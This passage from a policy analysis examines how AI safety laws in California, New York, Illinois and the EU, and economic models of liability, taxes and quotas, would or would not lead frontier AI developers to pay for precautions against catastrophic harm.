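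## What have AI laws managed to require so far?

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models. These laws require safety plans, reports and, in one state, audits, and they fine developers that fail to produce them. None of them makes a developer pay for the harm itself, whereas a perfect contract would charge the developer in the running example $300 billion if its system caused the damage.

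| Measure | Conduct covered | What triggers a payment | Maximum payment | Who must prove what | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents | Breach of a duty, or refusal of information, access or corrective measures | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission: an intentional or negligent breach | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
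| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Missing document or report, false statement, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney General: the violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Official recognition of AI auditors | Nothing | None | Nobody; an audit can be evidence in a lawsuit over harm | January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 |
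| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors | No payment by developers; auditors can lose their registration | None for developers | State agency: the auditor's misconduct | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Violation of the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General: the violation | January 2027 |
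| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Violation of the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General: the violation | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Nothing | None | Nobody | Signed September 2026 |

### California's self-written promises

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it should miss fewer reasoning models than the thresholds Ball criticised. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with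 a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

A developer must then follow its framework, but it largely decides what to promise. SB 53 sets no minimum safety standards, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose the developer in the running example promises to spend $6 billion on precautions. Breaking the promise would save it $6 billion and cost it at most $1 million per violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations, but the Attorney General would have to find at least 6,000 for the fine to match the saving. A developer that feared such a count could promise less in its framework.

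SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only incidents in which someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. LawAI concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably did not qualify. If a system caused $300 billion of harm, a developer that had followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53. A developer that hid the incident would risk a fine of $1 million, whereas in the earlier example the fine had to exceed $600 billion to make reporting worthwhile.

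SB 53 relies partly on employees to expose what companies hide. It bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This is the law's only shift in the burden of proof, and it doesn't help victims of an accident.

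The fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trained such a model would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. This spares start-ups the penalty, but it also exempts the companies most likely to be judgment-proof.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and the penalty for failing to file a required disclosure is $1,000 a day.

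Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that carries the same maximum fines. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit checks compliance, so a developer that kept every promise in a weak framework could pass even if its system were dangerous.

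A draft of California's SB 53 would also have made audits compulsory from 2030, when legislators expected the auditing industry to have grown enough, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law leaves them out. Instead, California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026.

SB 813 lets a state agency recognise qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the agency's standards is relevant but does not settle the case. The original bill, which resembled Ball's proposal, would have shielded developers from liability if they met third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Without that shield, developers have less to gain from an audit, but a lenient auditor can no longer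 protect them from liability to victims.

An auditor recognised under SB 813 may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule would not stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with future business. AB 1405 addresses conflicts of interest more generally. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law, and they may not audit a company if a financial or other interest would impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules.

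### Europe's broader duties

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than the state laws do. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

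A developer can therefore break European law by leaving a serious risk in place, even if it has kept all its own promises. The duty to reduce risks is what Kaplow calls a standard, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers some guidance on what it requires. The European Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, before anyone is hurt.

An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some of these duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. From 2 December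 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The delay did not cover general-purpose models, but it may still affect their developers. A company that prepared early for the 2026 deadline spent money sooner than it needed to, and others may now wait to see whether the next deadline is also postponed.

### How large would the fines have to be?

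The fines are tiny compared with the $300 billion harm, but a fine can deter carelessness without equalling the harm. In the running example, any fine above the $6 billion cost of precautions would make the developer take care, if the regulator always noticed carelessness.

| Fine | Amount | Share of the $300 billion harm | Share of the $6 billion saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
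| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| EU, developer with turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| EU, developer with turnover of $200 billion | $6 billion | 2% | 100% |

Only the European fine could be large enough, and only for a company with turnover above $200 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, is above that threshold, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. If the Commission noticed only half of careless releases, the threshold would be $400 billion.

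The Commission's power to withdraw a model is a greater threat. If the Commission stopped a careless release before the developer had earned any revenue, the developer would lose the whole $10 billion. It would therefore take care if it thought the chance of being stopped was above 60%. But a careless release is hard to recognise that early, because safety tests are poor at predicting what a model will do.

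The American laws may influence developers more through the evidence they create than through their fines. If published frameworks and audits raised the chance of proof from 40% to 60%, the developer in the running example would start to take care, even though the fine for a missing framework was trivial. SB 53 explicitly leaves other legal remedies in place, so a victim might use a developer's broken promise as evidence of negligence.

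This works only if the documents contain useful information. An incident report under SB 53 needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the summaries of internal risks they send to the state are exempt from public records requests. A developer worried about lawsuits also has a reason to keep its framework vague.

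### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

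It could still have some legal effect. If a signatory lied about how it managed catastrophic risk, California could fine it under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. And if outside auditors became normal among leading developers, a court might ask why a careless developer had not used them. Both effects depend on companies keeping their promises or claiming to.

### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

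California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, get yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

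SB 1047's fines would have depended on harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the Attorney General could also have sought damages. This made the bill closer to the perfect contract than any of the American laws in the table. But the fines alone would have been too small. If the computing power had cost $2 billion, a first fine could have reached $200 million, less than a thousandth of the harm in the running example.

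Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict standards to basic uses of large models, even in low-risk settings. OpenAI had argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and some developers of open models feared being held liable for what others did with their models.

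Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that voluntary commitments from AI companies are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. Supporters also thought it sensible to start with the most powerful models, because the risks of those models were the hardest to foresee.

Newsom's objection about size can't fully explain the veto, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with vast computing power. He may have thought a crude threshold was acceptable for a law that requires reports, but not for one that imposes a duty of care backed by damages. If the threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, having to publish documents is only a small burden on its developer. This reasoning would also explain why California ended up with a law about documents.

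The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds majority, but it has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, so legislators who wanted a law had to write one that Newsom would sign. They weakened even SB 53 before passing it. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

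### Why Europe dropped its liability directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases in which a victim had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The proposal would also have helped companies that suffered harm, unlike the Product Liability Directive, whose presumptions are for injured individuals.

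In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments, several of which doubted that it was necessary. Industry groups argued that the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act were enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added that countries would have implemented the AI Liability Directive differently, so it would not have created uniform rules.

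Axel Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to industry lobbying. He argued that withdrawing the proposal would leave victims with different rules in each country and that the uncertainty would benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups also wanted to keep the proposal, because an ordinary person has little chance of showing how an opaque system caused a loss.

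Both sides had a point about uniformity. National rules would still have differed under the directive, because a directive sets a goal and lets each country write its own rules, but they differ even more without it. The Commission could have proposed a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but governments that could not agree on a modest change to the rules of proof would probably not have accepted a stronger measure.

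### What the count of state bills leaves out

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By both this count and Curl and Rozenshtein's, roughly one bill in eight or nine passed.

Legislators agree much more easily on some subjects than on the duties of large developers. Curl and Rozenshtein report, for example, that nearly all states have banned fake intimate images made without consent. A count of the bills that passed also leaves out changes to their contents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count as successes, although legislators had cut SB 53's maximum fine by 90% and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect.

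Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the main duties to June 2026. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The duty of care therefore never took effect, though a 2024 tally of AI requirements would have included it.

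### Is ordinary tort law enough?

Some critics think legislatures should not write special liability rules for AI. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that the law should focus on the harm rather than the tool. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, and existing law covers it. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which a company that breaks consumer protection law cannot defend itself by blaming its AI.

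Lyons also expects special rules to do harm. Companies that fear lawsuits may avoid AI even where it would make fairer decisions than people, and an AI system is easier to test and correct than a prejudiced manager. Start-ups and charities, unlike large companies, often cannot afford the lawyers and audits that such rules require. He does not estimate how much these laws have reduced the use of AI.

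The AI Frontiers article argues that ordinary tort law is probably not ready to regulate AI. Developers have not settled on common safety practices that courts could use to judge negligence, and judges may lack the expertise to choose between competing ones. The article also warns against relying on state legislation, because states lack expertise too, there are too few qualified auditors, and companies may produce paperwork instead of safety. It calls for Congress to set clear national rules.

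Lyons's argument is strongest for cases like the job applicant's, in which the victim knows whom to sue and the employer can usually pay. Ordinary tort law does not solve the two problems in the running example, where victims may be unable to prove their case and the developer may have less than $300 billion.

But lawmakers can address weak proof without a rule specific to AI. Lyons accepts that the law should change if it protects people inadequately, and the EU's presumptions about defective products apply to all software. A general rule like this avoids arguments over what counts as AI. His concern about small companies also applies less to laws such as SB 53, which place their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

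A special rule is easier to defend if it changes who pays. A Rhode Island bill pending in 2025 would have made developers liable for some injuries to people who were not using their systems, even if the developers had been careful. AI Frontiers describes this as close to strict liability. The bill would have made cases easier to prove but would not have helped victims of a developer with too few assets to pay damages.

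### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's.

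The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to cancel state laws. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute cancelling them. The administration could still discourage new state laws. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate.

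The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. But the Democrats will have only 56 seats in the new Senate, four fewer than most bills need, and Trump could veto the bill.

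Technology companies want a single national standard. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the industry group behind the second count of state bills, argues that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. The largest developers face less conflict than one might expect from the number of state laws, because all three states use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "same core regulatory template".

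Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But he objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". States could not respond to a new danger during the freeze, even if Congress did nothing about it.

A federal minimum would avoid the freeze, but courts would have to decide which laws were stronger. For example, the federal law might require reports within 72 hours while a state allowed 15 days but imposed larger fines, so each would be stricter in one respect.

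The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also preserve laws that apply to everyone, including ordinary tort law, so victims could still sue for damages. But it could weaken the states' power to demand reports and audits, and victims might then lose some of the evidence they need to win.

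## How do the three frictions combine?

Better evidence helps victims only if some law entitles them to damages and the developer can pay. Suppose the developer in the running example has $100 billion, victims can prove their case 40% of the time, and liability begins so late that it covers only a quarter of the developer's exposure. If the developer skips the precautions, it expects to pay

5% × 25% × 40% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion,

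against expected harm of $15 billion. Precautions would reduce this payment to $0.1 billion, so the developer would have to spend $6 billion to save $0.4 billion.

The developer takes care only if an accident would cost it more than $150 billion on average. The table shows how close each reform comes to that figure.

| Friction removed | Average payment per accident ($ billion) | Expected payment without care ($ billion) | Developer's choice |
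|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | Skips care |
| Proof | 25 | 1.25 | Skips care |
| Payment | 30 | 1.5 | Skips care |
| Legislation | 40 | 2 | Skips care |
| Proof and payment | 75 | 3.75 | Skips care |
| Proof and legislation | 100 | 5 | Skips care |
| Payment and legislation | 120 | 6 | Skips care |
| All three | 300 | 15 | Takes care |

Better evidence would change developers' behaviour once the other two problems were gone. If a government improved only the courts and saw no change, this would not show that evidence doesn't matter. Richer developers would take care after fewer reforms. One with $200 billion would do so if proof were certain and the law covered its whole exposure.

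### Remedies that get in each other's way

With a 40% chance of proof, courts would have to award $750 billion instead of $300 billion to make up for the unproven cases. But a developer with $100 billion pays $100 billion under either award, so the larger award changes nothing. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, proves more generally that raising an award beyond the injurer's wealth has no effect. In the running example, the larger award makes the developer take care only if it has more than $375 billion.

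A developer's limited wealth also undermines a duty to report incidents. Suppose again that reporting raises the chance of proof from 40% to 90%, and that the regulator discovers one in four concealed incidents and then takes everything the developer has. A developer with $100 billion expects to lose $90 billion if it reports an incident. If it stays silent, it expects to lose only $55 billion, because there is a 55% chance that the victims or the regulator will catch it, assuming the two act independently. The regulator cannot close this gap with a larger fine because the developer has no more money to take.

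Other remedies avoid one friction but face another. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, so a tax on AI would not need the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. The tax has to fall on something measurable, such as data centres' electricity use. But a system developed carelessly may use as much electricity as one developed carefully, so the tax may have the same defect as a flat charge on deployment.

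One remedy can also make another more effective. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a statute required the $6 billion of precautions, victims would only have to show that the developer had skipped them, not that a careful company would have taken them.

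### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying the percentages assumes that they are independent, but large harms may be easier to prove than small ones. Suppose half of all accidents cause $20 billion of harm and half cause $580 billion, so the average is still $300 billion. If the law had no gaps, a developer with $100 billion could pay $60 billion on average. If victims could prove 40% of both the small and the large cases, it would pay an average of $24 billion per accident.

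If victims can instead prove 80% of the catastrophes and none of the smaller accidents, the average chance of proof is still 40%, but the developer pays an average of $40 billion per accident. If they can prove 80% of the smaller accidents and none of the catastrophes, it pays an average of $8 billion.

A catastrophe that shut down hospitals across a continent would probably leave plenty of evidence, and investigators would have strong reasons to examine it. Better records would then add little, because the developer could not pay for the damage even if its liability were proven.

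One friction can also cause another. Lawyers have little reason to investigate a company with no money, so a developer's lack of assets may reduce the chance that anyone proves a case against it.

### Liability or safety regulation?

A government can make companies pay for the harm they cause or tell them how to behave. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies know more than officials, and regulation works better when companies cannot pay or are likely to escape suit.

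Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred. If all developers in the running example took care, courts would hear roughly one case for every hundred systems, while a regulator would have to inspect all hundred. But even if each inspection cost $100 million, the saving would be small compared with the $12 billion of expected harm that precautions prevent per system.

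Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts proof and payment into one formula. A company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. If it has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q after causing harm, it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

Each company knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across companies, so it has to set one standard for all. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones spend too little. Under liability, companies respond to their own risk, but too weakly if q is below 1 or h exceeds y. Regulation alone is therefore better than liability alone if companies are similar enough, or if q or y is low enough.

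In Shavell's numerical example, the harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and a regulator acting without the courts should require each company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Company's assets | Chance of suit | Better policy if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

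In the first two cases, it is best to combine liability with a lower standard. Fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed the standard, so the regulator can relax it for the safer ones. In the last case, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. If lawsuits were certain and every company could pay in full, liability alone would be best.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies do not. Regulation is then more useful if companies underestimate the risk, as optimistic developers do in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

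Schmitz objects that Shavell's case for combining safety regulation with liability assumes that courts never adjust damages to account for lawsuits that victims fail to bring. If courts do adjust them, and all companies have the same wealth, using both policies is no better than using the better one alone. Schmitz finds that using both can still help when companies differ in wealth. A safety standard controls companies too poor for liability to work, while liability makes richer companies do more than the standard requires. If the regulator could set a separate standard for each level of wealth, it would regulate the poor companies and rely on liability for the rich ones.

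California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite by placing its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. This makes sense if only rich companies can build the most dangerous models, because even they may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

### When courts are unpredictable

Using both liability and safety regulation can also help when companies can pay in full and victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) studies a company that is liable only if it was negligent, but does not know how much care a court will demand.

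In their model, extra care reduces the expected harm and improves the company's chance of escaping liability. The company takes too much care if it is only slightly unsure what the court will demand, because a little more care makes it much less likely to be held liable. It takes too little if it is very unsure, if it expects courts to be lenient, or if further precautions are very expensive.

Suppose courts would hold the developer in the running example liable 35% of the time if it skipped the precautions and 20% of the time if it took them. The developer would expect to make 10 − 5.25 = $4.75 billion without the precautions and 4 − 0.6 = $3.4 billion with them, so it would skip them. If courts instead held every careless developer liable, but also half of the careful ones, the developer would take the precautions. It would even spend another $1 billion on useless paperwork if that guaranteed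 a favourable verdict, because it would save $1.5 billion in expected damages.

Kolstad and colleagues show that adding a minimum safety standard always leads the company to take more care. The standard therefore helps only if the company would otherwise take too little. It should also be lower than the level of care that is best for society, because a company that is unsure what the court will demand will do more than the minimum.

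This requires courts to be free to demand more than the standard, and van der Merwe and colleagues say American courts usually are. They also found little if any case law in 2024 on companies that develop general-purpose AI, so developers may well face the kind of uncertainty that leads to too little care. But Schmitz points out that the model does not explain why anyone should use liability at all, since its regulator could simply require the best level of care.

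### Letting the developer choose

In *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2004) consider a regulator that does not know how much harm a company could cause, although a judge may find out after an accident. They show that if the company's level of care is verifiable, the regulator can achieve the best outcome for society by offering a menu of rewards, penalties and required levels of care. Otherwise, some inefficiency remains.

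Such a menu could separate the two systems that the law could not distinguish earlier, one capable of causing $300 billion of harm and the other $30 billion. Suppose each developer can either take the precautions and owe no damages, or skip them and pay for any harm. If both can pay in full and proof is certain, only the developer of the more dangerous system takes the precautions, which is best for society. But this menu has the same weakness as the choice between a fast track and a test track. If the developer of the more dangerous system has only $100 billion, it expects to pay just $5 billion in damages, so it skips the precautions too.

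*The Regulator and the Judge* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2009) adds the problem of finding out how much money a company has. It concludes that the authorities should put more effort into checking a company's safety measures than its finances before an accident, and should investigate only its finances afterward.

### Requiring care directly

If a regulator can verify care, it does not need the developer to be able to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose the regulator forbids deployment without the precautions. The developer with $100 billion expects to make $3.9 billion by complying, even though all three frictions weaken liability, so it takes care and society gains $1 billion.

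The rule could work even if the regulator discovered violations only after deployment. If the regulator could fine the developer its entire $100 billion, inspectors would need to catch only about 6% of violations for the expected fine to outweigh the $6 billion saved.

But inspectors have to be able to tell real care from sham tests. If the developer could pass inspection by spending $1 billion on sham tests, it would expect to make $8.5 billion. Society would lose $6 billion, compared with $5 billion without the rule. If the only penalty were a blocked release, inspectors would have to catch nearly half of the shams before real care became more profitable for the developer.

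Legislators also have to name the right precautions or find a way to avoid naming them. They could set a safety goal and let the developer choose how to meet it, by requiring a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). In the paper's illustration, the developer has to show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year.

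Requiring a developer to argue that its system is safe makes the law easier to write but harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether the argument is sound. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for making such arguments are at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous systems are safe.

Requiring care also does not stop judgment-proof developers from releasing too many systems. The developer facing all three frictions would deploy any system that earned more than $6.1 billion, but careful deployment benefits society only if revenue exceeds $9 billion.

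### Which friction matters for which harm?

The best remedy for a harm depends on which friction stops the developer from taking care. In the running example, precautions cost half as much as the harm they prevent, so a developer takes them only if it expects to pay for more than half of the harm. The table applies this test to a developer with $100 billion. The probabilities are invented, and the table assumes the law covers every case.

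| Harm | Chance of proof | Share of harm the developer can pay | Share it expects to pay | What would raise this above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent destroys a hospital's records ($50 million) | 90% | 100% | 90% | Already above half |
| Small frauds against a billion people ($30 billion) | 2% | 100% | 2% | Better proof |
| One system causes a long power failure ($300 billion) | 90% | 33% | 30% | Greater ability to pay |
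| A criminal uses AI to design a virus ($3 trillion) | 20% | 3% | 0.7% | Both |

Liability is well suited to harms like the damage to the hospital. Shavell gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree in his garden and hits a neighbour's garage. The person cutting the tree knows more about it than any official, can probably pay for the damage, and is easy to identify. Trout adds that when a product causes the harm, market forces also encourage companies to be careful.

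Many diffuse harms never reach a court. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Better proof would not be enough for some other harms, such as election interference, because they do not fit easily into a body of law concerned mainly with injury and property damage.

A harm spread across many people may also be easy to measure but too small for any one of them to sue over. Faivre and Cen report that an Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. An electricity tax suits this harm much better than it suits the harm from a dangerous model, because electricity use causes the higher bills.

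A developer's lack of money limits the damages it can pay for the largest harms, and judges may limit them further. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that judges sometimes restrict liability for enormous losses because they consider it unfair or bad for society. If a government had to choose between regulation and tort law for advanced AI, Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably favor regulation, but they want tort law to support it.

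The designed virus is the hardest case for liability, because liability would need both better proof and more money to work. A duty to take care could still work if inspectors could tell whether a model would help someone make such a virus. Barnett and Thiergart were more hopeful about tests for misuse than about tests for harm that an AI system causes on its own.

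## How should a regulator act when a gap will remain?

Inspectors may be unable to tell whether a new AI model is safe, and its developer may be unable to pay for the worst harm the model could cause. The regulator then knows that a gap will remain even after the courts collect all they can. It can still tax development or limit it beforehand, because neither requires proof that the technology is harmful.

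### When a limit works better than a tax

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with limits when the regulator does not know how much companies gain from the activity it regulates. Suppose a developer can deploy a system at any scale l. Each additional unit of deployment is worth either 12 − l or 8 − l to the developer, with equal probability, and the regulator must act before it knows which. Each additional unit also harms other people, and the harm per additional unit grows with scale. The table shows how far the best tax and the best limit fall short, on average, of what a fully informed regulator could achieve.

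| How fast the harm from another unit rises | Best tax per unit | Loss under the tax | Best limit | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (0.25 per unit) | 2 | 0.1 | 8 units | 1.6 |
| Steeply (4 per unit) | 8 | 6.4 | 2 units | 0.4 |

When harm rises slowly, the right scale is 6.4 or 9.6 units, depending on what the system is worth. Under the tax, the developer chooses 6 or 10, which is nearly right, while the limit keeps the scale at 8 in both cases. When harm rises steeply, the right scale is 1.6 or 2.4 units. The limit of 2 is close to both, but under the tax the developer deploys either nothing or 4 units. In this setting, a limit is better than a tax if the harm from each additional unit rises faster than the unit's value to the developer falls.

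Advanced AI may resemble the steep case if a system is almost harmless up to some scale and catastrophic beyond it. But the companies in Weitzman's model have private knowledge about their own costs and gains, whereas an AI developer may also know more than the regulator about the danger, and the developer keeps learning.

### A developer that learns in private

Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model covers this case. In it, a developer irreversibly raises the level l and learns in private while doing so. The developer and the regulator start with the same belief, μ₀, that the technology is beneficial. The regulator announces how much the developer will pay if it stops at each level, regardless of whether the technology turns out to be harmful, and the developer decides whether to take part.

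Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each schedule of payments by its worst case, because the regulator does not know what the developer might learn. For each schedule, they assume that the developer learns in whatever way is worst for society. They then look for the schedule that leaves society best off under that assumption.

Their main theorem is that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota achieves the best possible guarantee. The developer pays the tax once, for permission to take part, and may then go as far as the quota without paying more. Let U(μ₀, l) and V(μ₀, l) be the expected payoffs of the developer and society at level l, given the initial belief and before any tax. The quota, L\*, is the level that maximises

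[U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0)] + V(μ₀, l),

and the tax is

λ\* = U(μ₀, L\*) − U(μ₀, 0).

The tax takes everything the developer expects to gain by going to the quota without learning anything more.

Suppose both sides think the technology is 90% likely to be beneficial. If it is, the developer and society each gain l. If it is harmful, the developer loses eˡ, half of society's loss of 2eˡ. The developer would stop at l = ln 9, or about 2.20, where 0.9 = 0.1eˡ. Society would stop at ln 4.5, or about 1.50. The sum of their payoffs is greatest at ln 6, or about 1.79.

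| Stopping point | Level | Developer's expected payoff before tax | Society's expected payoff before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No development | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Society's choice | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota | 1.79 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Developer's choice | 2.20 | 1.08 | 0.18 |

The tax is 1.01 + 0.10 = 1.11, which leaves the developer just willing to take part.

The quota is higher than the level society would choose because Koh and Sanguanmoo count tax revenue as a benefit to the regulator. A higher quota lets the developer earn more, and the regulator can tax those earnings away. But social value already includes the developer's gains, so the tax only moves money within society. If the regulator gives revenue no weight, the quota should be 1.50. A government that valued a dollar of revenue at 30 cents more than a dollar in private hands would set it at 1.63.

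### Why nothing guarantees more

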